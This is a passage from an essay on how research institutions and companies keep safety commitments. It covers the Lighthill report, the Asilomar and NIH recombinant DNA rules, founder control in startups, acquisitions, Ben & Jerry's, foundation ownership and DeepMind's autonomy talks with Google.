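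Lighthill approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain. He dismissed most of the work meant to connect the two, particularly robotics, and doubted that AI was a coherent field. Michie wrote an impassioned defence, but Christopher Longuet-Higgins, in Michie's own department, sided with Lighthill because he valued AI only as a way to understand the mind. Members of the department had already been quarrelling over administrative work and access to computers, as Bushell (2025) recounts in *Brain boxes*. Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974.

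*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows from Lighthill's papers that the council gave him a preliminary steer. He may well have reached similar conclusions without it, because he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Communications of the ACM goes further, describing the report as commissioned to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. At the least, the council chose a reviewer whose known views suited its doubts. Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, helped write a 1982 review that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

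In the United States, the Lighthill report led the Defense Department to have a panel review DARPA's AI programme. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, where researchers had built the mobile robot Shakey. Lighthill's influence on this is hard to judge because Congress and Heilmeier were pushing in the same direction. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, maintained that the report "didn't affect this country".

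### Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn became head of the computing office in 1979 and made a larger budget a condition of taking the job. He wanted to restore basic research and drew up a plan for what became the Strategic Computing programme. He pictured it as a pyramid, with better chips at the bottom supporting better computer designs, which would support better AI. Military uses would follow, though nobody could specify them far in advance.

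DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think he could sell this plan to Congress. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a newly recruited computer scientist, rewrite it. In her version, military applications determined what AI researchers should build, and the AI determined what computers and chips were needed. The Army would get a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system for managing battles. Cooper also insisted on timelines running to 1993. Kahn agreed to provide them only if the document carried no author's name.

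The vehicle's target was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, finding its own way and avoiding obstacles. The planners estimated that it would need an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) that could process 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. Kahn, who ran the office, thought it was unrealistic to fix such specific goals so early. He lost the argument because DARPA itself depended on Congress for money, and Cooper had to offer Congress something it would fund.

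The programme brought in a lot of money. The table combines the National Research Council's figures for basic and applied AI research, including Strategic Computing.

| Federal funding for AI research ($ million) | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic | 21.6 | 36 |
| DARPA, applied | 56 | 151 |
| Rest of the Defense Department | 11 | 42 |
| Civilian agencies | 17 | 45 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |

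DARPA spent more on basic AI research in 1988 than in 1984, but basic research's share of the agency's AI spending fell from 28% to 19%. About 60% of the Strategic Computing money went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI, more than 20 were established defence companies. Researchers who wanted to work on speech, vision or expert systems could get money more easily than under Heilmeier if their work fitted the programme's applications.

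DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme over ten years and never got the machine intelligence it had promised. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones for the big military projects, partly because the AI did not work well enough and partly because it was hard to fit into larger systems. The agency dropped the weaker parts and continued the rest under the name "high performance computing".

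### Biologists write their own rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. Their method was simple enough for many laboratories to use.

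In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* on behalf of a National Academy of Sciences committee. They asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and the other would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium. By contrast, Szilard's attempt in 1939 to stop publication on fission had failed when one team refused to join.

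The signers also asked the NIH director to set up a committee to draft guidelines. They were inviting their funder to regulate them, and by writing the first draft themselves, they could shape the rules the NIH enforced.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Many wanted to get back to work. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, argued for using bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory, which gave the meeting a middle course between a ban and no restrictions. Lawyers warned the scientists that they might be liable for accidents. On the last day a large majority agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones.

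The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference ended. Dozens of biologists protested that one of its early drafts of the safety guidelines was weaker than what scientists had agreed at Asilomar, and the committee tightened it. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing, then issued the guidelines in June 1976.

### How the NIH enforced them

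The guidelines set four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments and equipment to sterilise waste |
| P3 | Controlled entry, safety cabinets, and air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated unit with airlocks, sealed cabinets, showers on leaving, and treatment of all air and waste |

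A separate scale covered biological containment. EK1 meant K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 meant a strain so disabled that no more than one cell in 100 million should maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required further animal tests to confirm this. Stronger protection on one scale could make up for less on the other, so a scientist copying random pieces of primate DNA could use P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The NIH banned some experiments, such as copying the genes for potent toxins or deliberately releasing recombinant organisms.

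A researcher first proposed a containment level. A committee at the researcher's university, later called an institutional biosafety committee, checked the laboratory and the training of its staff. The scientists who reviewed the grant application for the NIH assessed the risk separately, and the national committee advised on new or difficult cases. Starting with the 1978 revision of the guidelines, a university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to apply them to all such work on its premises, whoever paid for it. One violation could therefore put other people's grants at risk, which gave colleagues and administrators a reason to watch each other.

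The NIH did use its power to withdraw funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. The NIH found that he had broken its rules, and he lost grant money. The NIH was less reliable at detecting violations. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for DNA before the NIH had certified the carrier. They destroyed the material and began again, but the NIH learned of the episode only months later.

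The NIH guidelines were easier to enforce than a company's safety commitments would be, for several reasons. They specified what each level required, which left less to argue about than a promise to be "adequately" careful. The NIH also had no product to sell, and it lost far less from a delayed experiment than an investor loses from a delayed product. It largely let scientists choose their own research topics, so they gave up much less control than the AI researchers did under Heilmeier.

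### Who was outside the rules

Private companies did not depend on NIH grants, so they did not have to follow the guidelines. Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. Companies generally said they would comply, and from 1980 the NIH let them submit projects for review voluntarily, but it could not punish those that broke the guidelines. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills that would have covered everyone doing gene-splicing research. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. From 1978, British law required both commercial and academic laboratories to notify the authorities of such work.

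The NIH rules hampered academic scientists in the race to produce human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard was working with copies of the natural human gene, so it had to take the experiment to a high-containment military laboratory in England, where contaminated material ruined it. Genentech's team built the gene from chemicals, a method that the guidelines treated more leniently, and succeeded that summer. The difference came more from the method than from Genentech's legal status, but it gave academic scientists a strong reason to want the rules loosened.

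The scientists who organised Asilomar had also set its agenda, which left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people and concentrated on laboratory accidents. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The national committee later added members from outside science, and from 1978 the local committees had to include people with no other tie to the university.

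It is less clear that outsiders would have written different safety rules. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study it. The panel recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra precautions, and in 1977 the council made those rules binding on everyone in the city, including companies.

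### Evidence and pressure

The NIH had good scientific reasons for relaxing the guidelines substantially in December 1978 and again in 1980, when it moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest containment level. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease concluded that K-12 was too weak to become an epidemic germ, even with foreign genes added. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then led a direct test, in which their team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 under the strictest containment and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

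The timing suggests that evidence was not the only cause. The NIH proposed its first major relaxation in September 1977, and the team published its mouse results in 1979, after the NIH had adopted the revision. By then American scientists were worried about foreign competition, companies were investing, and Congress was threatening to pass a law that many biologists disliked more than the guidelines. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright argues that these interests shaped how people used the evidence. She points out that the Falmouth meeting had dealt mainly with epidemics caused by one strain, and much less with risks to laboratory workers or with other organisms.

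Wright is persuasive about the speed of the change and its extension beyond K-12. For K-12 itself, though, the evidence clearly indicated lower risk, and later experience has supported that conclusion, since nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research. The scientists of 1974 had promised caution until they knew more, so relaxing the rules as they learned was consistent with that promise.

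In 1981 David Baltimore and another member of the national committee proposed making the guidelines voluntary. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar. In February 1982 the committee voted to simplify the guidelines further but keep them mandatory for institutions that took NIH money.

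## Founders, investors and buyers: what studies of companies outside AI show

Investors in companies such as Genentech set their own conditions. Economists have followed thousands of young technology companies from first funding to sale, and can say roughly how often founders lose control and what happens to the research afterwards. They measure company value, patents and departures rather than safety commitments, so their results are only indirect evidence about such commitments. Evidence about promises that founders tried to protect from later owners comes mostly from individual companies, such as the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and from European businesses owned by foundations.

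### How founders lose the board

A startup's board hires and fires the chief executive, approves large budgets and decides whether to sell the company. Investors' contracts often let them veto these decisions, but only a majority of the board can initiate them. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced who held that majority between 2002 and 2017 in 7,780 startups that had raised venture capital (money from funds that buy stakes in young companies). At the first funding round, founders and their executives controlled 47% of the boards. By the fourth, investors controlled 62%.

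In between, many companies went through a stage in which neither side had a majority and an independent director held the deciding vote. A typical board then had two executives, two investors and one outsider. Ewens and Malenko think the outsider is there to mediate, because such directors were more common where a quarrel was likely. Companies whose first investors included a fund with a record of replacing chief executives were 19% more likely to have one. The arrangement was often temporary, and when control shifted, it went to the investors 85% of the time.

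Founders' shrinking shareholdings explain only part of this shift. The need for money also matters, and Ewens and Malenko have good evidence that the effect is causal. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power, so startups in some lines of business no longer had to buy as much hardware. Investors then became less likely to control boards in those lines than in others. AI laboratories' need for computing power has instead grown, which should help investors gain control unless they are competing hard to invest. As more money became available to startups generally, the proportion of startups that investors controlled after the second funding round fell from 60% of those first funded in 2003 to about 25% of those first funded in 2013.

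Kaplan and Strömberg studied the contracts for 213 investments made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. Investors had a majority of the votes in 53% of the deals if the founders met every target and stayed long enough to earn all their shares, and in 69% if they did not. In 95% of the contracts, though, investors would lose their special shares if the company listed on a stock exchange at a high enough price, typically three times what they had paid.

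The contracts discouraged founders from leaving, which weakened their threats to do so. In 41% of the funding rounds, founders who left early would forfeit some of their shares, and in about 70% they could not work for a competitor after leaving. The bans on joining a competitor matter less in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because courts there rarely enforce them. Kaplan and Strömberg obtained the contracts from 14 investment firms they already knew, which were probably better than average, and all the deals predate the peak of the internet boom.

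### What it costs founders to stay in charge

Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, and within two years he had given investors three of the five board seats. Before the next round of funding, the board replaced him with a more experienced chief executive, who sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne regretted the decisions that had led to his removal. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could and kept control of the board.

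Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tested whether founders generally face this choice between control and money. He used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups from 2005 to 2012. A company scored 0 if its founders held neither the chief executive's job nor a majority of the board, 1 if they held one of these, and 2 if they held both. Each extra point went with a fall of 0.158 in the natural logarithm of the company's value when he compared the same companies over time, and 0.199 when he used all the responses. Since

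e<sup>−0.158</sup> ≈ 0.854 and e<sup>−0.199</sup> ≈ 0.820

a company was worth about 15% or 18% less for each extra point of founder control. Wasserman reports falls of 17.1% and 22.0%, but those percentages are how much *more* a company was worth with one point less.

The relationship was stronger in companies at least three years old. It did not differ reliably between industries that need a lot of capital and those that need little, which is surprising if the need for money drives the relationship. Only 10–20% of the companies invited each year answered the survey. Comparing a company with itself over time removes fixed differences between companies, but it does not remove the effects of changes within a company. For example, a startup whose product suddenly succeeds will become more valuable and also attract investors who demand board seats. Investors may also pay more for shares in a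 company they can control. Wasserman does not assume a direction of causation.

Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, tried to separate the effect of replacing a founder from the circumstances that lead to it. About 15% of the 11,929 startups in their sample, founded between 1995 and 2008, replaced at least one founder. Those startups were less likely than the others to list on a stock market or be sold. But investors often replace founders because a company is already in trouble, so this raw comparison is weak evidence of whether the replacement helped.

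Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in the law on non-compete agreements in 14 states. Where courts enforced these agreements more strictly, experienced executives found it harder to change jobs, so investors had fewer candidates and replaced fewer founders. When Ewens and Marx looked only at differences in replacement caused by these legal changes, the result reversed. Replacing a founder made a listing or an attractive sale more likely, especially if the founder then left the company. The method assumes that the legal changes affected startups' success only through founder replacement, which is open to doubt because non-compete law also affects how easily a startup can hire engineers.

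Studies from other countries are less favourable to replacement. Chen and Thompson's *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (2021) found that among 4,172 Danish startups, those that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that did so and survived grew considerably faster. Wang's *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (2019) found that young companies in Britain did worse after senior managers left. Wang studied managers whose opportunities elsewhere had improved because of a local business policy. Those companies may well have wanted to keep their managers, whereas investors who push out a founder usually have a successor in mind.

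None of this shows that investors would protect a founder's promises, because the measure of success is the company's price. An investor could raise that price by dropping an expensive commitment, and replacing the founder would then count as a success.

Keeping the founder does not guarantee that a company keeps its original plan either. Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, compared startups that lost a founder to an early death with similar ones whose founders lived. Because such deaths have little to do with a company's prospects, this is a fairly clean test of a founder's effect. According to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, the sample included 33,000 startups, and losing a founder lowered the chance of a major change, meaning a move to a new industry or location, by about 24%. So founders are often the people who change a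 company's direction. A founder who keeps full control of a laboratory may be as able as an investor to abandon an early safety commitment.

Founders also help companies keep their employees. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) uses founders' deaths in the same way and finds that more employees leave after a founder is gone, particularly in older and larger startups. A founder's departure may therefore remain a serious threat to investors long after the founder has lost control of the board.

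### What happens to research after a sale

Some companies that attract buyers have already made one big discovery and have little prospect of another, so their research might have declined even without a sale. To account for this, Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, compared companies acquired in friendly mergers with companies whose mergers fell through for reasons unrelated to research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. He measured the novelty of a company's research by how often later patents cited that company's patents.

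After a conglomerate in a different line of business bought a company, the novelty of the company's research fell by about 60% relative to companies whose mergers were never completed. Purchases within the same line of business produced no such fall, so a change of owner alone was not enough to cause it. The drop was larger in conglomerates whose headquarters already moved money actively between divisions. Seru's explanation, which resembles Aghion and Tirole's account of control, is that headquarters cannot judge novel projects well, researchers who might lose their budgets have reason to oversell such projects, and managers who expect overselling avoid them. Conglomerates with more novel research also tended to let divisions control their own research budgets.

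Inventors left at similar rates in Seru's two groups. The difference came from those who stayed, whose work fell in average impact by more than half. The buyers' market value and profits still did no worse than those of the comparison group, partly because the buyers turned to joint ventures and alliances with outside researchers. A buyer can apparently let an acquired laboratory's original research decline without losing much money.

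Koh, Wang and You (2020) repeated the comparison with failed mergers and also found that acquired companies became less innovative. But they also found gains after mergers, and higher research productivity in conglomerates than in companies with a single line of business. These results can both be true if acquired companies become less innovative while other parts of the group benefit from what the acquired researchers bring.

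The same pattern appears among engineers. Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, studied 54 purchases by American chip companies between 1991 and 1998. For five years after a purchase, the acquired inventors were less productive than inventors at similar companies that had not been bought, but they lagged behind their new colleagues at the buyer for only two years. In *Buying companies for new competencies*, Kapoor told INSEAD Knowledge that reorganisation disrupts work temporarily, while large companies find it very difficult to match the incentives of small ones. The acquired inventors seem to have settled into the buyer's normal way of working. They did better when the two companies already had similar routines and when the acquired company was relatively large.

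A larger and more recent study of biotechnology, *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2022), followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010, using companies acquired later as the comparison. Acquisition reduced inventor retention by 13.5% and citation-weighted patent output by 35%. Output fell more for inventors who stayed with the buyer than for those who left, especially if their expertise was specific to the old company. Ornaghi and Cassi (2023), in *Acquisitions, Inventors' Turnover, and Innovation*, describe the evidence of lower patent output after pharmaceutical mergers as robust.

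Patents are an imperfect measure of research. A buyer might patent less because it prefers secrecy, or because it has moved scientists from new discoveries to finishing a product, which may be what it paid for. The studies show that acquired researchers' work changes a great deal even when nobody dismisses them, but not who ordered the change.

J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School used US Census records to study the whole workforces of high-tech startups that larger companies bought between 1990 and 2011. His data covered about 3,700 purchases and 230,000 acquired workers, according to Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*. Somers reported in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that 33% of the acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of ordinary new hires with similar skills and experience.

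Kim argues in *Organizational Mismatch* (2020) that the difference comes from choice, because new hires pick their employer, while founders and early investors usually decide on a sale without asking the staff. Departures were more common when the two companies differed more, and high earners were more likely to leave. Some left to start their own companies. Kim suggests in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* that they did so when a buyer gave their ideas low priority, and founders and other top earners accounted for much of the effect.

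Seru found no extra departures and Kim found many, but they made different comparisons. Seru's comparison group was companies whose mergers had failed. A failed merger may itself unsettle people, so these companies probably lost more inventors than they would have if no merger had been attempted.

The later version of Kim's work, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, shows a smaller gap where the founders stayed and where the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. This gives researchers some reason to bargain to keep their startup separate when they sell it. The evidence is weaker than Seru's because buyers may leave alone the units that were already working well.

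### Buying a project to end it

A buyer may also want the research to stop. A company that already sells a drug gains less from a similar new one than an outsider would, because the new drug would take sales from the old one. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 drug projects. Acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were about 23% less likely to continue in development than those that did not.

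If buyers were simply bad at running other people's projects, both groups should have suffered equally. The effect was also stronger where the buyer faced little competition or had years of patent protection left, because a new rival would reduce its profits most in those cases. Cunningham and his colleagues estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were of this kind. A disproportionate number fell just below the size at which American competition authorities review a purchase. Buyers rarely record such a motive, so it had to be inferred, and some of the cancelled projects may have been wasteful duplicates.

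Drug projects are unusually easy to count, and nobody has a comparable figure for safety research. But a buyer would have a similar incentive if a laboratory it had bought was producing evidence against the buyer's main product.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield opened an ice-cream shop in Vermont in 1978, and their company became known for its political campaigns. In April 2000 its directors agreed to sell it to the consumer goods group Unilever for $326 million. *The Truth About Ben and Jerry's* (Page and Katz, 2012) disputes the common account that the law forced them to accept the highest offer. The founders and an ally held close to half the votes through special shares, the company's charitable foundation had a separate vote on any merger, and Vermont law let directors consider more than the shareholders' returns. The directors could have relied on these defences but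 chose not to test them.

They instead negotiated a new safeguard, a merger agreement under which Ben & Jerry's kept its own board inside Unilever. Unilever appointed only a minority of the members, the independent directors chose their own successors, and the arrangement had no end date. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the essential elements of the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board in good faith. The independent directors could sue if Unilever broke the agreement.

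This gave the directors more power than the government's scientific advisers on the atomic bomb, who could only make recommendations. In *Ice Cream Social*, Edmondson (2014) describes how the possibility of a lawsuit helped the directors win new social commitments from Unilever around 2010.

A much more expensive disagreement began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. It planned to let the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, expire at the end of 2022. The announcement also said that the ice cream would stay on sale in Israel. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the independent board, objected that the board had not approved that part. Several American states responded to the announcement by selling their pension funds' holdings in Unilever or refusing to buy more, and Zinger sued.

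In June 2022, Unilever sold Zinger the Israeli business, with the right to use the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. He could keep selling in the West Bank, so the ban never took effect. Unilever regarded the sale as a financial and operational matter, while the independent directors thought it plainly concerned the social mission. The agreement divided these responsibilities between them but did not specify who would decide a question that involved both. In Hart's terms, Unilever kept the residual control rights, since it owned the assets and could sell them.

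Ben & Jerry's sued its parent in New York that July. In August the judge declined to block the transfer because he thought the harm the directors feared was too speculative. The two sides settled in December, and Zinger kept the business.

In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, accusing it of breaking the settlement by suppressing statements in support of Palestinian refugees and a ceasefire in Gaza, and of threatening to dismantle the board. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, over his support for the social mission and without the required consultation. Unilever rejected the accusations.

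By then Unilever was preparing to separate its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Cohen campaigned for Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to sympathetic investors, but Magnum refused. Greenfield resigned in September 2025, after 47 years, and wrote that the independence promised in the merger agreement was gone. In December Magnum became a separate listed company. It introduced new rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit on service that disqualified Mittal and two other directors. Magnum had pointed to an audit that found weak controls at the Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation, where Mittal was a trustee. She described the criticism as an attempt to weaken the board.

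The agreement had real effects for about two decades, and in 2021 the board made and announced a decision that was costly to the company's owner. Few safeguards have done as much. But Unilever could escape the decision by selling the part of the business it applied to, without amending the agreement. The directors' power to choose their successors also proved less secure than it looked once the company's owner claimed a right to decide who was eligible.

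### Companies that belong to foundations

Founders who want to rule out a hostile buyer can give the company to an industrial foundation, a kind of nonprofit parent. The foundation has no owners, so no investor can buy it or vote out its board. The board typically chooses its own members and must follow a founding charter, and a public authority supervises the foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used a related structure.

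The votes and the profits need not go to the same place.

| Company | Who has the economic stake | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (Danish drug maker) | Novo Nordisk Foundation, about 28%, through a holding company; other investors hold the rest | The foundation, about 77% |
| Carl Zeiss (German optics company) | Carl Zeiss Foundation, 100% | The foundation, whose statute forbids it to sell |
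| Bosch (German engineering company) | Robert Bosch Foundation, about 94% | A separate industrial trust, about 93% |

Novo Nordisk does this with special shares that carry ten times the votes of its ordinary ones. At Bosch, the charity receives most of the dividends but has no votes. The people who run the trust cast the votes but own no significant stake, so they gain little personally from higher profits.

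Most of the statistical evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations also control Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less and changed their managers less often than other companies. Their chance of surviving for 40 years was about 60%, against about 10% for other companies. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that foundation-owned companies performed no worse than the rest.

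The survival figures probably overstate how much foundations help companies survive. A founder who sets up a foundation usually has a large, profitable company to put in it, so businesses that fail in their first years never come under foundation ownership. Foundation ownership also makes a takeover very unlikely, so any study that counts a takeover as the end of a company gives foundation-owned companies an automatic advantage. The performance result is more informative. On average, the Danish companies did not underperform, although economists might expect a company to do so if its controlling owner has no personal interest in profit.

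Foundations can also act forcefully. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, its foundation pressed for faster changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over the following month. The foundation had real as well as formal authority, and it used that authority to try to make the company more competitive.

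### A lasting mission and a costly limit

The physicist Ernst Abbe, who created the Zeiss foundation, wrote into its statute in 1896 that workers would get pensions and paid holidays and that no manager could earn more than ten times the average worker's pay. The company introduced an eight-hour day in 1900. Abbe then measured the output of 233 workers and found that they produced slightly more in eight hours than they had in nine. The shorter day served both the mission and the company's profits, so it is weak evidence that a foundation will keep a promise that loses money.

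A charity and a trust have shared ownership of Bosch since the 1960s. Their independence from the stock market did not prevent a violation that harmed people outside the company. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise employees who had supplied carmakers with engine controls. The software in some of these controls let diesel cars emit more nitrogen oxides than the rules allowed. The charity and the trust may not have known enough about engine software to notice the violation.

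Charitable owners also face a conflict of interest. A foundation pays for its grants out of dividends, so a safety limit that reduces the company's profits also reduces what the foundation can give to medicine or education. Its board can sincerely believe that selling more serves the mission. The Ben & Jerry's directors had no such stake in sales and were willing to give up a market, but they could not stop the owner from selling the business there. A foundation can refuse such a sale, but whether it will also give up income depends on what its charter requires and how much its board knows about the product.

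## DeepMind inside Google, 2013–2026

DeepMind is an AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014 and, as part of the sale, promised an ethics board and a ban on military use. The founders then spent years asking for a legal structure that would make such promises hard for Google to break, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

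### The terms of the sale

DeepMind's founders were in a better financial position than ALZA's managers in 1978. The company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for 1843 magazine. Google beat Facebook to the purchase (Efrati, 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*), and Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had also wanted to buy it. Google paid about $600 million. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating, and he expected to use Google's money and computers while continuing to run DeepMind himself.

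Google agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology. Hassabis has said that under the acquisition agreement no DeepMind technology would "be used for military or intelligence purposes". Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026, includes the quotation in the essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

A contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement set out the board's powers. Hodson learned of it from anonymous sources, who told him that senior barristers in London had written it and that it gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. One source thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google. Another said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and nobody published the members' names.

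If those sources were right, the agreement would apply only once AGI existed, and researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. Google could argue that a Go-playing program, a hospital app or a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users was not AGI, and so use any of them without asking the board. As with Hart's coal contract, the owner would decide whatever the agreement left open.

### Seven years of talks

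Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, gives the fullest account of what followed, in a book excerpt that the magazine Colossus published in March 2026. The safety board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Four months later, Musk helped found OpenAI, a competitor. By 2019, when Hodson's sources described the board's strong legal powers, it had not met for more than three years.

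The founders looked for a sturdier arrangement. One proposal was a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company, created in 2015) and three independents. Neither side could have outvoted the other without help from the independents, so much would have depended on who chose them. Ewens and Malenko found that startup boards balanced in this way often don't last, but startups lose that balance mainly because they keep raising money, and DeepMind was asking for a permanent arrangement.

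In 2016 the two sides agreed on a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal's main points, but the deal fell through. The founders also made a plan to leave Google with $5 billion in funding, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion.

DeepMind's accounts give some idea of how far that money would have gone. It lost £282 million in 2017, after charging other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Without those customers the shortfall would have been

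£282 million + £54 million = £336 million

or roughly $430 million at that year's exchange rate. Hoffman's pledge would have covered about two years at that rate, and the full $5 billion more than eleven. In practice the money would have run out much sooner, because the cost of training leading AI models rose steeply in the following years.

Under terms that the two sides discussed in 2018, DeepMind would have stayed close to Google and received $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, about four times its loss in 2017. Fixing the budget for a decade would have taken away one of an owner's simplest means of control, deciding each year whether the research is worth paying for. But DeepMind would still have depended on the company it wanted to be independent of, and would have faced the same problem when the ten years ended.

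In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the talks about autonomy were over. The Wall Street Journal broke the story the next month, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduced part of its report. The founders had asked, among other ideas, for the kind of legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Instead they got a review board of mostly senior Google executives. Google said Suleyman was a member, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), but by then he had left DeepMind for a job at Google.

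The founders were also asking for more power for themselves, and three board members from DeepMind would not obviously have been more cautious than three from Alphabet. The independent members in the plan were the most likely to protect outsiders.

### Why Google could refuse

Hassabis had ways to put pressure on Google. Many of DeepMind's researchers felt closer to him and his mission than to the parent company, and Google didn't want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity. AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, beat a champion in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed its competitors in 2018. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who ran Alphabet, had been interested in AI since early in his career. Hodson concluded in 2019 that Google had so far interfered little with DeepMind.

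But Google was the only shareholder, and the terms of the sale made it expensive for the founders to leave. They and the early employees would receive full payment only after staying for a set period, and one source told Hodson that Alphabet had extended the founders' period by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. Kaplan and Strömberg found similar terms in many venture capital contracts. Any backers of a breakaway laboratory would also have had to hire the researchers away from Google, which could offer them more to stay.

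Intellectual property was another obstacle to leaving. Hodson reported that the sale terms stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. That protection did not give the founders a right to take the property with them. DeepMind's programs and patents belonged to the company, which Google owned, so a group that left would probably have had to rebuild years of work.

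Meanwhile AI was becoming more valuable to Google. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, took over Alphabet from Page in December 2019 and saw AI as the key to Google's future. That gave Google more reason to get involved in DeepMind's work, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. In 2014 DeepMind was a promising laboratory with little bearing on Google's products. By 2021, giving DeepMind more independence would have meant giving up control of a technology that Google's main products were coming to depend on.

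### Two outside panels

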